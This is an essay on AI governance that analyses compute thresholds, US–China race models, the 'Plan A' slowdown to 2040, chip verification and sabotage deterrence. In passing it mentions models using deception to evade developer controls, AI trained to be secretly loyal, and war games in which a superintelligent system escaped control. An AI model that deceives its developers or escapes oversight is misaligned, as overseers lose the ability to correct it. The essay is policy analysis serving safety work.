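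Methods can change faster than the law. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When lawmakers chose this threshold, the most capable models seemed likely to need that much computing power. Yet most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it, so a rule that applied only above it could miss some of the models it was meant to cover. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing also relies on a computing-power threshold, so it would need a much lower one or a second criterion based on what a model can do.

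Definitions of accidents can become outdated just as quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the earlier federal draft, unlike the state laws, counted some incidents as critical even if nobody was harmed. But the state laws covered cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, and the draft did not. Those cases may be the most important kind of warning as models become more capable.

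Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues against writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place". He prefers a competitive market of independent assessors who are held accountable for real-world results. These assessors could change their tests within weeks, but competition could lower their standards, and real-world results come too late to guide them when the danger is an unprecedented catastrophe. Congress could instead set the aim in law and let an agency revise the thresholds and tests. That is quicker than passing a new law each time, but it gives the agency more discretion and companies more reason to try to influence it.

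## Agreements between countries

Suppose C, the most dangerous of the invented developers, is abroad, and a national law caps the risks from A and B at 10 percent but doesn't apply to C. If the first developer decides the outcome, the law lowers the overall risk from 16.5 to 13.5 percent, and covering C as well would lower it to 7.5 percent. If any developer can endanger everyone, the law lowers the risk from 54 to 49 percent, and covering C as well would lower it to 23 percent. The law could even do harm by slowing A and B down. If that raised C's chance of being first from 20 to 30 percent, the overall risk in the first case would be 16.8 percent, slightly more than without the law.

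If the United States slowed its AI development, China might slow down too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that Chinese developers copy much of their progress from American ones. He suggests that the United States could begin alone by requiring frontier companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research and training. He thinks they now use about half for those purposes, and that the change would slow AI progress by perhaps 25 to 50 percent while letting China catch up only a little. These are off-the-cuff estimates, and the argument holds only while Chinese developers are behind.

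### How rival states differ from rival companies

No authority can force the United States and China to keep an agreement, so each has to detect and punish the other's breaches itself. Two companies in the same country, by contrast, can sue each other, and a regulator can fine or close either of them.

A company that loses a race loses customers, but a state may fear losing the ability to defend itself. Kokotajlo gives the example of a nuclear power that expects a rival's AI to find a way to neutralise its weapons within months. States also have trouble telling defence from attack, since an AI system that finds flaws in a country's own networks can find them in a rival's.

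States know less about each other's AI work than companies do. Companies sell their models to the public and hire each other's engineers, while a government can put a project on a military base and treat foreign inspectors as spies. But an agreement between states needs fewer parties than one between companies, because most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and each government can impose the terms on all its companies.

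### Accelerating or holding back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, model two countries that choose once, at the same moment, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less effort to reduce risk. The model makes these assumptions:

- Exactly one country develops AGI first. It gets *A*, and the other country gets a smaller benefit, *B*.
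- If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*.
- If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which represents the shared danger.
- Both countries know these values and agree about them.

A country that accelerates while its rival holds back gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of being first, but bears the shared loss *c*. With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.3 for *x*, the gain is 16. The table shows what a country can expect when *c* is 10 and when it is 30.

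| This country | Its rival | Result if the cost is 10 | Result if the cost is 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds back | Holds back | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Holds back | 66 | 46 |
| Holds back | Accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 30 |

With a cost of 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. With a cost of 30, each country does best by matching its rival. If both hold back, neither gains by switching, but if each expects the other to accelerate, both will accelerate.

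The same numbers can be used to work out how much trust a deal needs. A country does better on average by holding back if the chance that its rival holds back is greater than 16 divided by the cost. This threshold is 53 percent when the cost is 30 and 16 percent when it is 100. Stronger evidence of danger therefore reduces the trust that countries need, and verification increases their trust in each other. When the cost is 10, even complete trust is not enough, and a deal would also need a penalty of more than 6 for accelerating.

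In this model, a country never holds back alone, however large the cost, because its rival's acceleration already creates the full danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this could change if two reckless projects were more dangerous than one. In the example, a country would hold back alone if its own acceleration added more than 16 to the cost.

In another version, the countries go through many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, they earn something from ordinary AI progress. Suppose the cost is 10 and each country chooses a pace and keeps it. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, holding back is stable only if it earns at least 0.7 more per round without AGI than accelerating alone does. If the chance is 50 percent, holding back has to earn at least 6 more. A deal is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems far away, provided slower development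 earns more in the meantime, which may not be true.

The countries can cooperate under weaker conditions if each can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms, this works only if each can see when the other speeds up.

### When the country behind takes more risk

In the RAND model, the two countries are equals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which one state starts ahead. Both states are competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Their knowledge grows partly by chance, so the laggard may catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or deploy a version of the technology. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

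In the model, whether a close race is more dangerous depends on how hostile the states are and how far behind the laggard is. If hostility is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky version of AI, which may push the leader to take more risk too. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer has to gamble. Greater hostility never makes the race safer.

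Safety research can increase the danger if it leads states to deploy more powerful technology. Suppose two moderately hostile states use the weak version of a technology, which has a 5 percent risk of disaster, because the stronger version has a 20 percent risk. If research cuts the stronger version's risk to 12 percent and they switch to it, the risk of disaster rises from 5 to 12 percent. More hostile states might already have been using the stronger version, in which case the same research would lower their risk from 20 to 12 percent.

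China lags by about seven months. This could leave it with no hope or give it a reason to gamble, depending on how large an advantage the first very capable system would bring. If the gap is small enough for China to gamble, keeping China slightly behind may be the worst choice.

### A slowdown until 2040

The most detailed proposal for an agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a story about what its authors think governments should do, not a forecast. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Other countries with large AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain join later.

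The deal mainly limits AI systems that do AI research and improve their own successors as fast as possible. According to an unofficial *Executive summary* of the scenario, all new training stops while the countries negotiate, then resumes under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts and use systems of that level to work on alignment. The countries would still need to agree on how to measure capability, and the objections to perplexity apply here too.

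Developers also have to publish how they train their models. Data centres used for training publish logs that anyone can read, including rival companies and foreign governments, while those that serve customers keep their users' data private. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the purpose as learning which research is frightening and then stopping it. Developers do not publish the parameters, because a secret project could use them and anyone could remove the models' safeguards.

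Publication helps companies that are behind catch up, and the ceiling stops the leaders from pulling away. Unlike a single international project, the plan leaves several developers near the frontier, so it matters much less which of them leads. But if the ceiling failed, many developers could build something dangerous.

In the plan Scott Alexander describes in *Introducing Plan A*, the slowdown would end with governments giving AI systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. This would happen around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are aligned. Humans would still decide ordinary policy. A mistake about alignment at that point could be impossible to undo.

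### Finding and watching the chips

Inspectors would have to check that declared chips are used only as their owners report, and that no large group of undeclared chips exists. Plan A starts with new chips. A few companies design the most advanced ones and a few factories make them, so the two governments could require every factory to sell only to licensed buyers, and could send inspectors to watch the deliveries.

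Governments would then look for existing chips. Most are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and sales records could help find the rest. Alexander reports an estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of them. The owners would move these chips to licensed sites where the other country's inspectors could work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of keeping track of chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras. Inspections could begin immediately, but only if countries let the inspectors in. Alternatively, chips could report their location remotely, which would require more advanced technology.

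Inspectors could know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing. To check, they could repeat a random sample of the calculations that a data centre's owner declares and compare the results. If 1 percent of the declared calculations were false, checking 300 would uncover at least one false one about 95 percent of the time. This would work only if the records covered everything the chips did, so inspectors would also need equipment that the owner could not fool. Alexander thinks the technology could be ready in one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Kokotajlo's interview, put the initial cost at less than $10 billion and the increase in the cost of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent.

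The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that rule, if one side hid 1.5 percent of the world's chips, it would need about 19 years to make the progress possible in one year with all of them. Kokotajlo adds that if a secret project with so few chips could reach superintelligence in two years, companies racing openly could do it in months. He therefore thinks that anyone who fears secret projects should worry even more about the present race.

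The team acknowledges in *additional research for plan a* that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain about these figures.

### What happens if a country cheats

If one country objected to another's research, it would begin with complaints, tariffs or other diplomatic pressure. As a last resort, it could destroy the other's new data centres. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". New chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its in Canada, where each could seize the other's without attacking its home territory. Kokotajlo says other host countries would work just as well.

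Plan A needs this threat because chips keep accumulating during the slowdown. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. Under the AI Futures Project's own rule, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If the deal collapsed and the chips survived, the race could be far more dangerous than if nobody had slowed down.

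Davidson doubts that a country would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres in response, China could expect to lose its own. The United States may also have copied its models and research results elsewhere, so China would suffer enormous losses without regaining equality. Detecting the cheating might also take days, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over.

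The threat may also weaken over time. Suppose losing its data centres would do a country 30 units of harm and domination by a rival would do it 100. Destroying the data centres is worthwhile only if this lowers the chance of domination by more than 30 percentage points. If the economy comes to depend on AI so much that losing the data centres would do 60 units of harm, the reduction must exceed 60 points. A country considering cheating would also have more to lose, but this would deter it only if it believed its rival would act.

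Kokotajlo replies that destroying data centres should have serious consequences, so that nobody does it over a trade dispute. If other countries are not frightened enough to act, he expects the danger to be lower than in an uncontrolled race, but those countries may be wrong about the danger. He worries most that regulators will approve a system that only appears safe.

Davidson would start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. If the deal failed, countries would need time to build more data centres. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra chips can also supply the additional computing power that a safer design needs, known as a safety tax. For example, if a system that reasons in readable words needed ten times as much computing power as one that did not, a world with plenty of chips could still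 use the safer design. Davidson replies that governments could add chips later if needed, but would find it very hard to destroy data centres that had become valuable.

### Preparing before there is a deal

Much of this equipment does not exist yet. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the plan's own assessment that core work on inspection, reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. A two-year programme to develop verification equipment would finish too late if governments began it at the start of Gan's 18-month takeoff period.

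The *Pacing the Frontier* statement asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Its signatories all worked at frontier companies, and a slowdown would delay some of their own projects. The statement asks for less than a pause, because a government that had the tools could still decide not to use them. People who disagree about whether AI development should slow down now can therefore still agree that governments should be able to slow it later.

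Kokotajlo recommends that governments pay for verification hardware, require more openness from AI companies and hire people who can evaluate models. He also wants each government to know where its own chips are. Rodriguez and Cox add devices that would limit existing data centres to running finished models, and audits that protect confidential information. Most of this work would be useful even without an agreement, because it would also help governments enforce their own rules.

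In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In early December 2026 the compact was still a proposal for negotiation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British AI law.

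The G20 includes the United States and China, and rules on reporting incidents could help each country learn about dangers the other had found. But the compact's four subjects don't include limits on the speed of AI progress or on computing power, so even if every member signed, a developer could follow the principles and still race.

### Keeping a lead through chip controls

The United States could try to extend its lead over China instead of slowing down with it. Export controls make it harder for Chinese developers to get the most advanced chips, but some had got around the controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A US rule closed part of this loophole on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim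 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

The rule could have a large effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That is a company's forecast of the worst case, and progress wouldn't necessarily be half as fast, because each new model could be a bigger improvement.

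A longer national lead gives American developers more time for safety work, but to use that time they would have to stop racing one another, and chip controls do not make them stop. The controls would reduce the danger from a careless Chinese developer, but in doing so they would make the outcome depend more on whichever American company or official was in charge.

Export controls on chips could make China either more or less careful about AI safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model, controls help if they leave China so far behind that it stops taking risks with safety, but do harm if China is still close enough to win by taking them. A hostile government might also respond by spending more on its own chip factories, which would make its AI projects harder to restrain later.

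Chip controls can also affect the chances of a deal. Alexander expects China to welcome an enforced tie with the United States if it believes it is losing, but an American lead also gives the United States less reason to accept one. Kokotajlo thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely, mainly because they encourage smuggling. If the Chinese government does not know where the smuggled chips are, it cannot prove that it has no secret project even if it wants to. He would either enforce the controls well or repeal them.

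### Threatening to disable a rival's project

States can also try to keep a rival from pulling ahead by threatening its project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state aggressively tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because both would suffer.

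The threat of sabotage can work without a treaty. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, a country gains 6 by accelerating alone. If it would lose 20 from being sabotaged, a 30 percent chance of sabotage would cancel that gain. Being ahead would then matter less, because a country could not turn its lead into domination. A country that feared falling behind would also have less reason to cut corners on safety, since it could stop a dangerous rival without overtaking it.

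Deterrence works only if each state can see what its rival is doing, knows what would provoke an attack and can still carry one out. The ability to attack may depend on who is ahead. A leader whose AI systems are very good at cyber defence could become immune to digital sabotage, leaving its rivals to choose between a physical attack and surrender. Each side would also have a reason to hide or fortify its data centres, which would make later inspections harder.

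Mistakes could be disastrous. If a government checks for a dangerous project once a month, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is about 70 percent. If one led to missiles landing near a major city, an attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe could start a war. Plan A's data centres in third countries are meant to reduce this danger, and its inspections would let a government ask questions before it attacked.

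### Cheating and algorithms that need few chips

Inspections do not remove the need for trust. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that countries would still have to trust the first declarations of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. The best reply is that a deal doesn't need perfect detection. In the RAND example with a cost of 30, a country needs only slightly more than even odds that its rival will hold back. But in estimating those odds, it has to consider how the rival might act after a change of leader as well as what inspectors see today.

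Better algorithms are a harder problem because they make every hidden chip more useful. If training became three times as efficient every year, after about four years the hidden 1.5 percent of chips could do as much as all the world's chips could at the start. Kaplan's evidence that algorithms have driven most recent progress strengthens this objection. A reader who replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers might even publish a method that makes an AI superhuman on modest hardware. That reader wanted to restrict the publication of AI research, much as governments restrict knowledge of nuclear weapons.

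Plan A tries to slow research on algorithms but also requires companies to publish what they find, so a country that broke the deal could start using every published method that the other countries had banned. Plan A accepts that restricting publication would have some benefits but raises the concern that it would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. Another reader pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew an extremely efficient method, each could use it without the other noticing.

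The danger is smaller if most new methods need large training runs to work well. Another reply to the announcement gives a rough estimate that 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Training on scattered equipment has also been difficult so far. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful attempt reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model and still used advanced AI chips. Limits on chips can therefore provide more time, but the hidden chips become more dangerous each year. Alexander gives this as one reason to finish the alignment work within a decade or two instead of stopping for much longer.

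### Emergency powers and lost benefits

Officials who control the world's AI chips could use that power against their opponents, and a system set up for an emergency might remain after it ends. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that governments would only have to watch specialised chips, not private computers. *Plan A* estimates that training one frontier model without them would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly.

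That addresses the fear of mass surveillance better than the fear that leaders will abuse their power. Kokotajlo says public logs would let people see whether a company or president was training AI systems to be secretly loyal, but he doesn't think this would be enough to stop someone who wanted to become a dictator. He suggests having a court or a congressional committee oversee the president's decisions. An agreement could also expire unless legislatures renewed it. This would protect against permanent emergency powers, but a country that wanted to cheat would know how long it had to wait.

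Slowing down could also lead to deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. If a safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, Plan A's ten-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about eight percentage points to save more people now alive than would die because of it. The delay could cause far fewer deaths than this, because Plan A lets countries use existing AI throughout and reach expert-level systems in the mid-2030s. Alexander expects such systems to cure diseases and produce very fast economic growth before 2040. If they are less useful than that, more people would die because of the delay.

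Some critics of Plan A don't expect superintelligence soon. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz agrees that people with this view should oppose the plan. They could still support work on verification, which is a much smaller commitment than a ten-year slowdown and would be valuable if their forecast proved wrong.

### Whether governments would agree

Each government has reasons to refuse a deal. American officials may not want to give up their lead, and Davidson warns that Plan A would nearly eliminate it by spreading chips and algorithms. If the deal then failed, China would have a much better chance of winning. Chinese leaders may think that their position will improve if they wait. Voters in a country such as Canada might not want foreign data centres that another power has promised to seize in a crisis.

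Kokotajlo replies that political limits can change quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, although they had been hostile and never fully trusted each other. In his team's roughly 100 war games, players representing the United States and China sometimes agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, after a superintelligent system had escaped control. The games are weak evidence about what real governments would do, but they show why a plan that waits for a disaster may be useless.

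An agreement would also have to last. The American-Russian nuclear weapons treaties, START and New START, together lasted for decades, until New START expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran began to fall apart after about two years. Plan A gives the risk of collapse as its main reason for continuing to develop AI slowly instead of stopping. If a complete stop collapsed after ten years, the world might return to the same race without the safety knowledge that more capable systems could have provided. Supporters of a complete stop reply that those systems are themselves too dangerous to build. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a shutdown, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

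The authors put the chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo estimates about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if they do. If the risk without a deal is 75 percent, the figure Gan used from the group's worked example, a 5 percent chance of adoption would lower the overall risk by 3 percentage points, and a 20 percent chance would lower it by 12. Work that makes a deal more likely could therefore be valuable even if the deal remains unlikely, but relying on a deal as the only protection would be unsafe.
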